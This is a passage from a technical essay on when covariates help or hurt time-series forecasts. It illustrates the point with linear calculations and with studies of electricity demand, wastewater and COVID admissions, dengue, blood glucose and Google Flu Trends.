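Training on clean data and then forecasting from noisy data does more harm (third column of the table). This can easily happen when a hydrologist fits a model to checked and corrected river records, then feeds it live gauge readings. A utility may likewise fit its model to measured temperatures, then use forecast ones, and a model trained on revised public-health figures may have to forecast from preliminary ones. When the noise has the same variance as the covariate, the mismatch cancels the whole gain, and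 with more noise the forecast is worse than one without the covariate.

Averaging several readings reduces the noise if x changes slowly. Suppose x has a persistence of 0.9, and both x and the noise in each reading have a variance of 1. Using only the latest reading leaves half the variance of x unexplained. The best weighted sum of all the readings leaves 30% unexplained. It gives the latest reading a weight of 0.30 and older ones progressively less. If x takes a new random value every period, averaging does not help, because old readings contain no information about the current value.

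Averaging also makes the signal slower to react. *Forecasting with measurement errors in dynamic models* (2004), a Bank of England paper, points out that the latest observations are the most informative about new shocks but are likely to be the least well measured.

### Electricity demand with noisy weather

In *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026) measured how much noise in the covariates cancels their benefit. They forecast hourly electricity demand a day ahead for New England, California and an unnamed North American utility. The covariates included temperatures and, for California, solar and wind generation.

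To set a realistic noise level, they fitted an ARIMA model to each covariate and measured its typical error. They then added random noise of 0.5, 1 or 5 times that size to the covariates' future values. The table gives the average percentage error for Chronos-2, which they trained further on each dataset, and for TimesNet, a neural network trained only on that dataset. Both models always received the past values of the covariates.

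| Dataset and model | No future covariates | Exact | Noise × 0.5 | Noise × 1 | Noise × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England, Chronos-2 | 3.23 | 1.67 | 1.94 | 2.46 | 7.29 |
| New England, TimesNet | 4.02 | 1.91 | 1.98 | 2.19 | 5.17 |
| Unnamed utility, Chronos-2 | 2.69 | 1.99 | 2.21 | 2.58 | 5.62 |
| Unnamed utility, TimesNet | 3.14 | 2.24 | 2.32 | 2.47 | 5.33 |
| California, Chronos-2 | 2.55 | 2.13 | 2.32 | 2.60 | 3.75 |
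| California, TimesNet | 3.08 | 2.40 | 2.43 | 2.50 | 3.72 |

Exact future covariates lowered Chronos-2's error by 16% to 48%. With noise at the level of a simple ARIMA forecast's error, the covariates lost most of their benefit for the unnamed utility and made the forecast slightly worse in California. At five times that noise level, they increased the error on all three datasets and more than doubled it on two.

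The large gain in New England needs careful interpretation. One of its covariates was the grid operator's own forecast of next-day demand, so a model could do well mostly by copying it.

These results fit the linear calculation, because the researchers added noise only when forecasting. The models had learned from exact covariates and kept relying on them when they became noisy. Further training helped. In California, Chronos-2 without further training had a higher error with covariates than with none, even at half the normal noise (2.76% against 2.72%).

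TimesNet handled noise better than Chronos-2 and had the lowest error on all three datasets at the normal level. Kaljevic and colleagues suggest that this is because it relies on repeating cycles, which random disturbances affect less, but they did not test this explanation. They made the noise independent from hour to hour. A real weather forecast can be too warm for a whole afternoon, and that kind of error is harder for a model to average out.

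### Leaving covariates out during training

A forecaster who can't train on realistic covariate errors can still train the model not to depend too much on any covariate. Hu and Ai (2026) did this in *Exogenous Dropout* by setting each covariate's whole past and future to zero with 30% probability at every training step and scaling up the remaining covariates to compensate.

In the linear model with one covariate x, dropping x with probability p during training and dividing the surviving values by 1 − p shrinks the fitted coefficient from β to (1 − p)β. With p = 0.3 and β = 0.5, the coefficient is 0.35. This raises the MSFE from 1 to about 1.02 when the covariate is exact at forecast time, but lowers it from 1.25 to about 1.15 when half of the covariate's variance at forecast time is noise.

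Hu and Ai found a similar pattern in neural networks. They forecast electricity prices in five markets, using day-ahead prices and forecasts of load and generation as covariates. The table gives the change in squared error from using DAG, an existing network that models the relationships between series, instead of a network that uses only past prices. Negative figures mean that covariates helped. The noise has the same variance as the covariates, and the shifted covariates are 3 to 24 hours out of place.

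| Covariates when forecasting | No dropout | Dropout of 30% | Dropout of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −27.5% | −26.1% | −21.9% |
| Noisy | +32.2% | +3.4% | −6.2% |
| Shifted in time | +24.8% | −7.9% | −13.9% |
| Missing (set to zero) | +23.7% | −4.3% | −10.4% |

Without dropout, noise turned a 28% gain into a 32% loss. The network was more sensitive to noise than the linear model, where the same amount only cancels the gain. Missing covariates cause a loss because a model fitted with covariates gives less weight to the series' own past than an autoregressive model would, and it keeps that lower weight when the covariates disappear. In the earlier example with φ = β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, setting x to zero in the ARX model gives an MSFE of 1.25, while an AR(1) model fitted without x gets 1.17.

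Hu and Ai tested five networks on three kinds of data, and dropout lowered the error from noisy covariates in 14 of the 15 combinations. Two of the three kinds were the water level of a Chilean reservoir and readings from a German weather station. On those two, DAG kept some of its gain even without dropout, whichever way they corrupted the covariates. Two of the five networks did not train reliably and were worse than the network without covariates even when the covariates were exact, and dropout did not fix that.

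Hu and Ai also built a network with a gate, ranging from 0 (closed) to 1 (open), that could in principle shut out bad covariates. On the electricity prices, after training with dropout, the gate's average setting was 0.73 with exact covariates and 0.60 with none, so on average it stayed more than half open even without covariates. DAG with dropout was more accurate than this network. Hu and Ai did not compare dropout with training on noisy covariates, which the linear calculation suggests is the more direct remedy when the forecaster knows what the noise will look like.

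### Three wastewater studies

Wastewater readings are noisy because rain dilutes the sewage, the population a plant serves changes, and laboratories differ. To forecast hospital admissions further ahead than wastewater's lead time, a forecaster must also predict the readings. Three COVID-19 studies reached different conclusions about whether wastewater data improve forecasts.

As described earlier, Radermacher and colleagues found no significant benefit from wastewater data in Germany, while Adiga and colleagues found that it made one model's forecasts worse and another's better in Virginia. *Wastewater surveillance provides 10-days forecasting of COVID-19 hospitalizations superior to cases* (Hill, Alazawi and colleagues, 2023) reported clear gains in New York State, using data from 109 treatment plants that served 13.8 million people.

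| Place | Horizon | Model without wastewater | Result of adding wastewater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1 to 7 days | ARIMA | Average error of 5.42% instead of 4.76% |
| Virginia | 1 to 4 weeks | ARIMA | 95% intervals at four weeks contained the outcome 43% of the time (ARIMAX) or 71% (VAR) instead of 51% |
| New York State | 10 days | Test positivity, vaccination, population data and current admissions | Average error lower by 5% to 15% |

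### What wastewater had to beat

Much of the disagreement between the German and New York results comes from the models without wastewater. The German one was an ARIMA model fitted to the latest 70 days. Hill and colleagues' model used only one past value of admissions, from the day of the wastewater sample. They report that autoregressive structures did not improve the fit, so they did not explore them much further.

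The way they used that single value probably made it look less useful than it is. Wastewater and test positivity (the share of tests that are positive) entered the model as logarithms, so doubling either one multiplies the forecast by a fixed factor. But current admissions entered without a logarithm, so each additional admission multiplies the forecast by a fixed factor. Epidemics grow and shrink by percentages, so a logarithm would have suited admissions too.

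The size of the errors also suggests that the models made poor use of recent admissions. Hill and colleagues used the mean absolute scaled error, which divides a model's average error by that of a naive forecast, usually for one step ahead. For the state total it was 15.25 without wastewater data and 13.54 with it. Forecasting ten days ahead is much harder than forecasting one, but that alone should not produce errors this large.

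The paper's title calls wastewater superior to case counts, and the evidence for that is reasonable. Case counts became a poor guide once people began testing themselves at home. But wastewater improved forecasts less than test positivity did. In the county data from spring 2022, adding wastewater to a model with vaccination and population data lowered the scaled error from 0.75 to 0.67, while adding test positivity lowered it to 0.57 and adding both lowered it to 0.53.

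The testing method also overstated how well the model could forecast. The researchers left out a random 20% of the records and predicted them from the rest. Because each record was a seven-day average, the model had usually been fitted to almost the same figures from the days on either side. When a model was fitted to data up to March 2022, its predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the left-out records but only 0.33 with records from the following months.

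The German results also depended on the comparison model, since wastewater seemed to help a random forest but not ARIMA. ARIMA's 95% intervals scored better without wastewater, with a relative interval score of 39.4 compared with 47.3 (lower is better). The researchers call this difference significant, although the confidence intervals for the two scores overlap.

### Forecasting the wastewater signal

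In Virginia, two models used the same wastewater data but performed very differently against the same ARIMA model, so the choice of comparison model can't explain the results there. The table gives the share of outcomes that fell inside the 95% intervals of the four-week-ahead forecasts in each phase of the epidemic.

| Phase | Forecasts | ARIMA | ARIMAX | VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 167 | 43% | 44% | 66% |
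| Plateau | 28 | 64% | 32% | 82% |
| Decline | 225 | 56% | 43% | 73% |

ARIMAX did no worse than ARIMA in surges, but it did worse in declines and especially in plateaus, where its intervals contained the outcome half as often. The plateau figures come from only 28 forecasts (18 successes for ARIMA and 9 for ARIMAX), so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Adiga and colleagues attribute the gap to admissions in a plateau depending strongly on their own recent values, which lets a simple model do well. ARIMAX has to estimate extra coefficients and forecast the wastewater signal, and both add error.

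The way ARIMAX calculates its intervals probably matters too. The researchers gave it forecast wastewater values as if they were known, and standard regression intervals ignore the error in such inputs. *Effect of regressor forecast error on the variance of regression forecasts* (2000) describes this omission as the main reason the intervals are too narrow, and Tashman (2018) gives forecasters the same warning in *Beware of Standard Prediction Intervals for Causal Models*.

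Ignoring error in the covariate forecast can make prediction intervals much too narrow. Suppose β = 2, the noise variance is 1 and the covariate forecast has a mean squared error of 0.5. The true error variance is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so a 95% interval based only on the noise variance will contain the outcome about 74% of the time.

A VAR avoids this because it forecasts wastewater and admissions together, so its intervals account for errors in both. That is consistent with its better coverage but can't fully explain it, since ARIMA's intervals used no covariate and still contained only about half of the outcomes. Wider intervals also improve coverage without making a forecast more accurate. However, the VAR still had the best WIS, which penalizes width, in the months after the public-health emergency ended in May 2023, when fewer people were infected.

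The evidence for the VAR's advantage is a little weaker than it looks because the 420 forecasts are far from independent. Adiga and colleagues compared the distributions of scores across weeks and locations, but one of the six locations was the whole state, whose admissions are the sum of the other five. Four-week-ahead forecasts made a week apart also share most of their errors.

Wastewater levels are themselves hard to forecast. Adiga and colleagues found that wastewater readings followed less regular patterns than hospital admissions. In *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data*, Alhassan, Karami and colleagues (2025) compared 11 models on wastewater levels for the United States and four of its regions, using 133 weekly forecasts starting in March 2022. ARIMA was among the best models in most regions for forecasts one and two weeks ahead. At three and four weeks, averages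 of models that build an epidemic from overlapping waves did better. A model that needs wastewater values a month ahead therefore relies on forecasts at the range where simple methods are weakest.

### What denoising added

Adiga and colleagues smoothed the wastewater signal with a filter that fits a short curve to each stretch of readings, and they reapplied it whenever a new reading arrived. Models generally did better with the smoothed signal than with the raw one, as the calculation about averaging predicts for a noisy covariate that changes slowly.

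ARIMAX and the VAR in the table both used the smoothed signal, so smoothing does not explain the gap between them. It also does not distinguish the Virginia study from the German one, because Radermacher and colleagues smoothed their readings too, using only the previous four weeks. The New York researchers used a seven-day average.

Differences between laboratories are harder to remove by smoothing. In New York, the correlation between wastewater and admissions ten days later ranged from 0.19 to 0.73 across five laboratory methods. Both extremes came from the same university, which changed its method in April 2022. The low figure covers a short period after the change, so the method may not be the only cause of the difference. Hill and colleagues let the model adjust the average level for each laboratory but gave wastewater one coefficient for all of them. The attenuation formula implies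 that this coefficient is too large for the noisy laboratories and too small for the accurate ones.

### Horizon and overlap

The German test was also easier for ARIMA because the hospitalization rate being forecast was an average over the previous seven days. Tomorrow's figure shares six of its seven days with today's, the next day's shares five, and the figure a week ahead shares none. On average across the seven-day forecast, three-sevenths of the underlying data had already arrived, so a covariate could help only with the rest.

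The New York researchers forecast a seven-day average ten days ahead, which shares no days with the current average. Wastewater readings also correlated best with admissions ten days later, so the researchers could use a measured reading instead of forecasting one. Both conditions were more favorable to wastewater than those in the German test. In Virginia the horizon was long enough for wastewater to add something, but during surges the signal led admissions by only one or two weeks, so the models had to predict the remaining two or three weeks of a four-week forecast without that lead.

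Late data shorten that lead further. Wastewater results in Virginia sometimes arrived one or two weeks late. Adiga and colleagues simulated both delays and found that the VAR became less accurate but still scored better than ARIMA. New York's laboratories were faster and reported 80% of samples within two days, which leaves about eight days of a ten-day lead. But rising wastewater levels identified only 56% of the two-week rises in admissions.

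### Wastewater in place of hospital data

Wastewater may be more useful as a substitute for hospital data than as an addition to them. Radermacher and colleagues trained a random forest to forecast hospitalizations from wastewater alone. Its average error was 6.66%, almost the same as with wastewater and past hospitalizations together, and lower than with past hospitalizations alone.

ARIMA was still much more accurate, so an agency with prompt hospital data has little reason to switch. But when hospital figures arrive late, a forecaster may have current readings from fewer than 200 treatment plants and no recent hospital data. The wastewater model would then be a reasonable replacement, but only temporarily, because the researchers trained it on hospitalizations from the previous 70 days.

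## How the value of covariates changes with the forecast horizon

Wastewater data helped in New York, where the forecasts were for ten days ahead, but not in Germany, where they were for at most seven. The studies differed in other ways, but there is reason to expect the horizon to matter. Tomorrow's hospital admissions will be close to today's, so a one-day forecast needs little besides the latest figure. That figure is a much poorer guide to next month's admissions, so a covariate has more room to help. But the covariate's latest reading also goes out of date, so a longer horizon doesn't automatically favor covariates.

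### How the weights move

Take again the model yₜ₊₁ = φyₜ + βxₜ + εₜ₊₁, in which x follows an autoregression with coefficient ρ. The one-step forecast is φyₜ + βxₜ. To look two steps ahead, the forecaster applies the equation again, using her forecasts of tomorrow's y and x:

ŷₜ₊₂ = φ(φyₜ + βxₜ) + βρxₜ = φ²yₜ + β(φ + ρ)xₜ

Today's x now matters in two ways. It changes tomorrow's y, and a fraction φ of that change carries over to the day after. It also helps to predict tomorrow's x, which will affect y in its turn. Every further step adds another term of this kind, and the sum simplifies to

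ŷₜ₊ₕ = φʰyₜ + β × (φʰ − ρʰ)/(φ − ρ) × xₜ

With φ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, the weight on the latest y falls from 0.5 at one step to 0.25 at two and 0.125 at three. Over the same steps, the weight on x rises from β to 1.4β and then to about 1.5β, after which it declines. The weight on x rises at first whenever φ + ρ is greater than 1.

A large weight doesn't guarantee a large improvement, because past values of y already contain some information about x, and new shocks make every forecast worse as the horizon grows. The table shows the net result for β = 0.5 when x and ε each have variance 1 and the forecaster knows all the coefficients.

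| Steps ahead | Weight on latest y | Weight on latest x | MSFE from past y | MSFE with x up to today | MSFE with future x known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 1.61 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 1.81 | 1.45 | 1.31 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 2.04 | 1.78 | 1.33 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 2.17 | 2.09 | 1.33 |

Observing x lowers the MSFE by 14% one step ahead, 20% three steps ahead and only 4% twelve steps ahead. The gain is largest at the middle horizon, where the latest y has lost most of its predictive value but the latest x has not.

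How long the gain lasts depends mainly on the persistence of x. If x takes a new random value every period, observing it lowers the MSFE by 20% at one step, 4% at two and 1% at three. If x is very persistent (ρ = 0.99), the gain is only 6% at one step, but it is about 14% at six steps and still 12% at twelve.

A covariate whose future values are known becomes more useful as the forecast horizon lengthens. In the last column, the reduction in error grows from 14% at one step to 38% at twelve. Calendar variables are known at any horizon, while weather forecasts provide future values for a few days at most.

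### Dengue in Mexico

Dengue is a good test of the formula because weather takes time to affect case counts. After a wet month, mosquitoes have to breed, bite an infected person and then bite someone else before the counts change.

In *Evaluating the performance of infectious disease forecasts*, Johansson, Reich and colleagues (2016) compared 39 models for forecasting Mexico's monthly dengue cases one to six months ahead, for the whole country and for 17 states. Two models were simple averages, 12 used only weather (temperature, rainfall and relative humidity), 16 used only past cases and nine used both. The data ran from 1985 to 2012. The researchers fitted the models to the first five years and forecast the next 18, refitting every month. They used those 18 years to choose models and kept the last five, 2008 to 2012, for a final test.

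Nationally, forecasting the average for the time of year explained about a quarter of the variation, and none of the weather-only models beat it. An AR(1) model did much better one month ahead, but two months ahead it was already worse than the seasonal average, as the shrinking φʰ would suggest.

Adding temperature to the AR(1) model improved it at every horizon the combined model could forecast. Johansson and colleagues then tried seasonal AR models, which also use cases from the same month in earlier years. This information stays available as the horizon grows, since any forecast of this July can use last July's cases. The seasonal models were more accurate at every horizon, and adding temperature to them made very little difference. The most accurate national model included temperature only at the three-month horizon.

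In the weather models, temperature worked best with a delay of four months, so this month's temperature could help only with forecasts up to four months ahead. To forecast five or six months ahead, the researchers would have had to forecast the temperature too, which they did not do.

Across the states, the best overall model used no weather data. It predicted how much cases would change relative to the same month a year earlier, using the previous month's change and the changes in the two previous years. The yearly coefficients were negative, so a season with a sharp increase tended to precede seasons with fewer cases. Johansson and colleagues think this reflects immunity after large outbreaks, which weather data do not measure.

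They tested this common model against each state's most accurate local model, judged by average error one to three months ahead. Nine of the 17 local models included weather. In the final five years, the common model was about 0.1% more accurate on average at one and two months, and more than 4% more accurate at three to six months.

The 4% is weak evidence about the value of weather data. Eight of the 17 local models did not use weather, and the researchers had chosen all 17 for short-range accuracy, which put the models at a disadvantage at longer horizons. The result is better evidence of the risk of choosing from many models, because with 39 candidates per state, some weather models will have looked good by chance. In Michoacán, the chosen model included temperature and performed poorly in the final test. Jalisco was the only state where weather clearly helped in both periods.

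None of the models forecast well enough at long range to guide planning, either. At horizons of three months or more, the 95% intervals for the peak season generally ran from almost no cases to more than Mexico had ever reported.

Results from Myanmar are similar at the shortest horizon. Zaw, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Dengue in Myanmar*, forecast monthly cases one month ahead using ARIMA models with and without weather. Weather improved the forecasts for all three regions tested, but the researchers judged the gains so small that collecting the data might not be worth the effort. Even those gains are probably overstated, because they picked the weather variables by their accuracy in the 12 test months, and some of the chosen models used rainfall from the month being forecast. Forecasts two and three months ahead were much less accurate in early trials, so the team dropped them, and the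 study can't show whether weather would have helped more at those horizons.

### Why the calendar can stand in for the weather

Temperature improved the plain AR model's forecasts in Mexico but not the seasonal model's, probably because it mostly provided information about the time of year. Suppose monthly temperature follows a smooth yearly cycle that rises and falls 3°C around its mean, and each month's departure from its usual temperature has a standard deviation of about 1°C. The cycle has a variance of 3²/2 = 4.5 and the departures have a variance of 1, so the cycle accounts for 82% of the variation in temperature. A seasonal model already includes the cycle, so only the departures can improve its forecasts, and their effect fades quickly. If a month's departure has a correlation of 0.3 with the next month's, the correlation three months later is 0.3³, or about 0.03.

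The calendar also copes easily with delays. Suppose that dengue responds to the temperature k months ago. With ω = 2π/12, a yearly cycle with a delay of k months is

sin(ω(t − k)) = cos(ωk) × sin(ωt) − sin(ωk) × cos(ωt)

A delayed sine wave is a weighted sum of a sine and a cosine with the same period and no delay. Temperature, rainfall and humidity may have yearly cycles of different sizes and act with different delays, but their combined effect is still a single wave with a period of 12 months. The forecaster can therefore replace all of them with one sine term and one cosine term. She needs only two coefficients, doesn't have to know the delays, and can calculate both terms for any future date. If the rainy season starts abruptly, she may need additional sine and cosine pairs with shorter periods.

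The two terms also pick up yearly influences that no weather station records, such as school holidays or the timing of mosquito control.

Chen, Chou-Chen and Liao (2026), in *Spatio-temporal modelling of dengue counts in the Central Valley of Costa Rica*, compared the two approaches on 988 weeks of dengue cases (2002 to 2020) in four neighboring municipalities. They fitted 16 models, which described the season with rainfall and maximum temperature, with a sine and a cosine, with both, or with neither. In both model families, the version with the sine and cosine had the smallest errors.

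These errors are for the same weeks that Chen and colleagues used to fit the models, so they don't measure forecasting accuracy. The comparison between the weather pair and the sine and cosine pair is still fairer than most in-sample tests because both have the same number of predictors. However, typical errors among the ten best models differed by only about 0.6 cases a week per municipality.

The timing of the peaks suggests that dengue's seasonal pattern depends on more than the weather. The four municipalities have similar yearly cycles of rain and temperature, yet the estimated dengue peak came in late September or early October in three of them and in July in Alajuelita. Alajuelita's seasonal pattern was weak, so the date of its peak is uncertain. If the difference is real, it would be hard to explain with a model that uses only the weather.

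### Sea temperatures in Colombia

The argument about the calendar doesn't apply to climate patterns that last more than a few months and don't repeat every year. El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, lasts for many months and returns irregularly, roughly every two to seven years. A sine wave with a 12-month period can't represent it, and its persistence makes it similar to the very slow covariate in the calculation above.

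Beal, Osorio and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Dengue*, tested such patterns in four Colombian cities at horizons of one, three and six months. They built a separate random forest for each city, calendar month and horizon, choosing its inputs from past cases, local weather, river flow, air pressure and sea surface temperatures around the world. They compared the forests with a linear regression on past cases. Because every calendar month had its own model, both the forests and the regression already included the average season.

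The table shows how many of the 48 random forests explained more variation than the reference. It also gives the average importance of two inputs, where importance is the share of a forest's fit that came from that input.

| Horizon | Random forests that beat the reference | Importance of past cases | Importance of the main sea temperature pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 56% | 9% |
| 3 months | 25 | 45% | 19% |
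| 6 months | 33 | 13% | 25% |

At longer horizons, past cases become less important and sea temperature becomes more important, much like their weights in the formula. Sea temperature can help at six months because it predicts local temperature. In Cali, sea temperature in a central part of the Pacific still had an average correlation of 0.49 with local temperature six months later. In Leticia, a city in the Amazon, sea temperatures had little predictive value, and the advantage of the climate models shrank as the horizon grew.

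Most of the gains came in cities and months that usually have little dengue. Three and six months ahead, the random forests cut the number of low-incidence months wrongly forecast as epidemics by 42% and 43%. Beal and colleagues suggest that past cases predict poorly when there are few of them, so climate data can help more.

The evidence for the three-month gain is mixed. When the researchers scored forecasts as whole probability distributions instead of single numbers, the climate models did worse than the autoregressive reference at one and three months and better only at six. A second type of climate model, a negative binomial regression, beat the reference in only 13% of cases at three months and 31% at six.

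The test may also have overstated the climate models' skill. Beal and colleagues left out one year at a time and predicted it from all the others, including later ones, which a real forecaster could not do. They seem to have chosen the sea regions by their correlation with dengue over the whole record, including the years they then predicted. Each model had at most 16 years of data, so chance correlations are a serious risk despite their check against randomly shuffled data. The reference was also weak. It was no better than a long-term average in 52 of 96 cases at three and six months. A model like Mexico's common one, which uses cases from earlier seasons, would have been harder to beat.

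The results from Mexico and Colombia don't necessarily conflict. Johansson and colleagues tested only local weather, which is mostly seasonal and changes quickly, while the Colombian gains came mainly from ocean covariates. Slow climate patterns plausibly improve dengue forecasts six months ahead, but confirming this would require testing such forecasts on later years against a good seasonal AR model.

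### Electricity demand minutes and hours ahead

A horizon in months means little unless we know how fast the series changes. James Taylor (2008), in *An Evaluation of Methods for Very Short-Term Load Forecasting*, studied electricity demand in Great Britain, where the weather starts to matter at horizons of hours rather than months. He used minute-by-minute demand from April to October 2006, fitting the methods to the first 20 weeks and testing them on the last ten, at horizons from one minute to one day.

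The best method that used only past demand was a version of Holt-Winters with daily and weekly cycles, which also corrects each forecast for the latest error. If demand is now 500 megawatts above the method's forecast, the method adds φᵏ × 500 megawatts to its forecast for k minutes ahead. The fitted φ was 0.998, so about 94% of the correction remains after half an hour, roughly 60% after four hours and about 6% after a day.

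National Grid, which runs the transmission network, used the weather-based method. The method forecast 10 or 11 points on the daily demand curve from weather forecasts and filled in the minutes between them from the shape of an earlier day's curve.

For horizons of up to 30 minutes, the weather-based method was not competitive, because temperature changes little in half an hour and current demand already reflects it. The weather-based method became more accurate than Holt-Winters at about four hours. A simple average of the two forecasts was the most accurate method from about one hour onward.

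One hour is probably a better estimate than four of when weather becomes useful. The two methods differed in more than their use of weather, and Taylor notes that the weather-based one captured little of the recent pattern in demand. Weather data could therefore improve a forecast well before the weather-based method became the better one by itself. The average of the two forecasts is closer to an ARX model because it uses both recent demand and weather. However, part of its gain may have come from how the weather-based method filled in the minute-by-minute values rather than from the weather.

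Two features of the test limit the result. The data include no winter, when cold weather might matter at shorter horizons. Taylor also smoothed out the public holidays and excluded the one in the test period from the scores, because National Grid forecast such days separately. A calendar covariate should help most on those days, even a few minutes ahead.

The electricity studies described earlier forecast a day to four days ahead, well beyond Taylor's four hours, and covariates helped in most of them.

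### Blood glucose after a meal

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it by injection or pump. Many wear a sensor that measures their glucose every few minutes. A forecast can trigger an alarm before their glucose falls too low, and some pumps use forecasts to adjust the dose automatically. The obvious covariates are the insulin a person has taken and the carbohydrates they have eaten. A meal raises glucose over the next hour or two, and insulin takes an hour or more to reach its peak effect.

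*MetaboNet-Bench* (Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) tested glucose forecasts up to an hour ahead on a public collection of 13 datasets, keeping only people who used insulin pumps and datasets that recorded carbohydrates. The table gives the root mean squared error 30 minutes ahead, in milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL), for the five models run both with and without the covariates. For scale, a person's glucose should normally lie between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

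| Model | Glucose only | With carbohydrates | With insulin | With both | Reduction from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GluForecast | 20.66 | 20.30 | 20.06 | 19.95 | 3.4% |
| UniTS | 21.10 | 20.81 | 20.65 | 20.44 | 3.1% |
| LSTM | 20.59 | 20.46 | 20.16 | 20.06 | 2.6% |
| LightGBM | 21.17 | 20.97 | 20.93 | 20.84 | 1.6% |
| Ridge regression | 22.16 | 22.05 | 22.14 | 22.03 | 0.6% |

GluForecast, the researchers' own neural network, gained the most. Repeating the latest reading gave an error of 26.28. GluForecast reduced that error by 21% using past glucose alone, and adding the covariates reduced it by another 3%.

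Jeffries and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of the covariates, but the difference could also come from how much history each model received. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and ridge regression, a linear model with shrunken coefficients, gained the least. Both received only two hours of history, while the other three models received about 14 or 15. Insulin can keep lowering glucose for several hours, so a two-hour history leaves out some doses that are still acting.

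The averages cover the whole day, and most half-hours don't come right after a meal. The gains were larger after meals and, to a lesser extent, after the extra doses people take to lower high glucose. The five-model comparison in the table covers only the 30-minute horizon, so it doesn't show how the gain changes with the horizon.

In *How Much Is Short-Term Glucose Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes Improved* (Zecchin, 2016), data on meals and insulin improved glucose forecasts 30 minutes or more ahead, but only in the two hours after a meal. At night, the methods with and without the data did equally well. Covariates can therefore help at a horizon of half an hour if something has happened that the glucose readings don't yet show. Overnight there is usually no such event, so a longer horizon adds less to the value of covariates.

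The two studies differ on which covariate matters more. In Zecchin's results, carbohydrates had five times as much influence as insulin at horizons of 45 minutes or more. In the table, insulin helps more than carbohydrates in four of the five models. The horizons differ, but data quality probably contributes too. Pumps record insulin automatically every five minutes, while people enter their carbohydrates by hand, at most a few times a day. Jeffries and colleagues filled gaps of up to 12 hours in the carbohydrate records with zeros, so an unrecorded meal looks the same as no meal, and a dose of insulin may be the only sign that the person ate.

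*From Prediction to Practice* (2026) warns that pumps give more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so a model may learn that more insulin goes with higher glucose. As with the shop's prices, this does not harm ordinary forecasts, for which insulin would still be useful. But it could mislead someone choosing a dose, because the model could predict that extra insulin would raise glucose.

As with dengue, timing can replace some detailed measurements. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Padua, Prendin gave glucose models only meal times and the recurring patterns in the series. These models forecast better than models that used glucose alone, and about as well as models that also had full data on meals and insulin.

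## Covariates whose relationship to the target changes

The calculations so far assume that a covariate will affect the target in the future as it did in the past. But the coefficient can change, the covariate can move outside its past range, or the way it is measured can change. After any of these changes, an ARX model that forecast well for years can do worse than an AR model.

### When the coefficient is out of date

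In the model used to explain Ashley's criterion, y responds immediately to x. If β was 0.5 in the data used for fitting but is now b, the ARX model still uses 0.5, which adds (b − 0.5)² to the MSFE. Leaving x out adds b² instead.

| True coefficient now | MSFE without x | MSFE with x and the old coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| −0.5 | 1.25 | 2.00 |

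The covariate x still improves the forecast as long as more than half of its original effect on the target remains. If the effect changes sign, the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) is 60% higher with x than without it.

Changing how x is measured can have the same result, even if nothing else changes. Suppose a laboratory adopts a more sensitive method that doubles all its readings. The model still multiplies them by 0.5, so its forecasts respond twice as strongly as they should, and its MSFE is 1.25, no better than without x. If the new method instead adds 4 to every reading, each forecast is too high by 2 and the MSFE is 5.

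If x really rises by 4, the opposite response is appropriate. The target then rises by 2, the ARX model forecasts this correctly, and a model without x has an MSFE of 5.25 in the first period. The readings are the same in both cases, so the forecaster has to find out why they rose.

### A useless covariate that jumps

A covariate that never had any effect can also make forecasts much worse. Suppose a forecaster includes one and estimates its coefficient at 0.1 instead of 0. With 100 observations, this is an ordinary estimation error, equal to one standard error. While the covariate stays in its usual range, the error adds only about 0.01 to the MSFE.

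Now the covariate jumps by 10 standard deviations. The forecast moves by 0.1 × 10 = 1, but the target doesn't move. The expected squared error rises by 1, which doubles an MSFE of 1. In the earlier table, 40 useless covariates raised the MSFE by only 68% with 100 observations.

After the jump, a covariate is still worth including if its true effect exceeds one standard error, but a wrong decision adds far more error to the forecast. A jump of d standard deviations multiplies the squared error from omitting the covariate and the squared error from estimating its coefficient by 1 + d², or 101 for a jump of 10. For a covariate with β = 0.2, the error from omission rises from 0.04 to 4.04, and the error from estimation rises from 0.01 to 1.01.

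This reasoning explains both the generous selection level that Castle and colleagues recommend and the caveat they attach to it. A generous rule keeps more useless covariates, usually those whose estimated coefficients are inflated by chance. If a useless covariate jumps by 10 standard deviations, the expected increase in the MSFE is about 0.58 when the forecaster keeps covariates with t² above 2, 0.28 with the 5% test, and under 0.1 with a 1% test.

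The 2018 simulations by Castle and colleagues show the same pattern with smaller jumps. The forecaster selected from five strong covariates and ten useless ones, and knew all their future values. When the useless ones jumped by four times the standard deviation of their shocks, the MSFE rose from 1.33 to 1.70 with selection at the 16% level and from 1.24 to 1.45 at the 5% level. When the forecaster used each covariate's past average instead of its future value, the jump made no difference because the jump never entered the forecast.

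In the journal version, Castle and colleagues report that an AR model of the target was almost always preferable when only irrelevant covariates shifted. But when relevant covariates shifted, models with covariates did much better than the AR model once the shift had appeared in the data.

### Google Flu Trends

The best-known case of a covariate failing is Google Flu Trends, which used the number of searches for flu-related terms to estimate the current week's share of doctor visits by patients with flu-like symptoms. The CDC publishes this share weekly, but its reports take one to three weeks to prepare, while search data are available almost at once.

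Google's engineers compared about 50 million search terms with 1,152 past CDC figures and chose the 45 that matched best. They combined these into a single covariate and fixed its relationship to the CDC figures in advance. The model used no lags of the CDC series.

With so many candidate terms and so few data points, some were bound to match by accident. Searches for many things rise every winter, as flu does. The engineers removed terms about high school basketball by hand, but other seasonal terms probably remained. In spring 2009 a new H1N1 influenza virus started a pandemic outside the usual season, and the system missed it. Google then revised the model.

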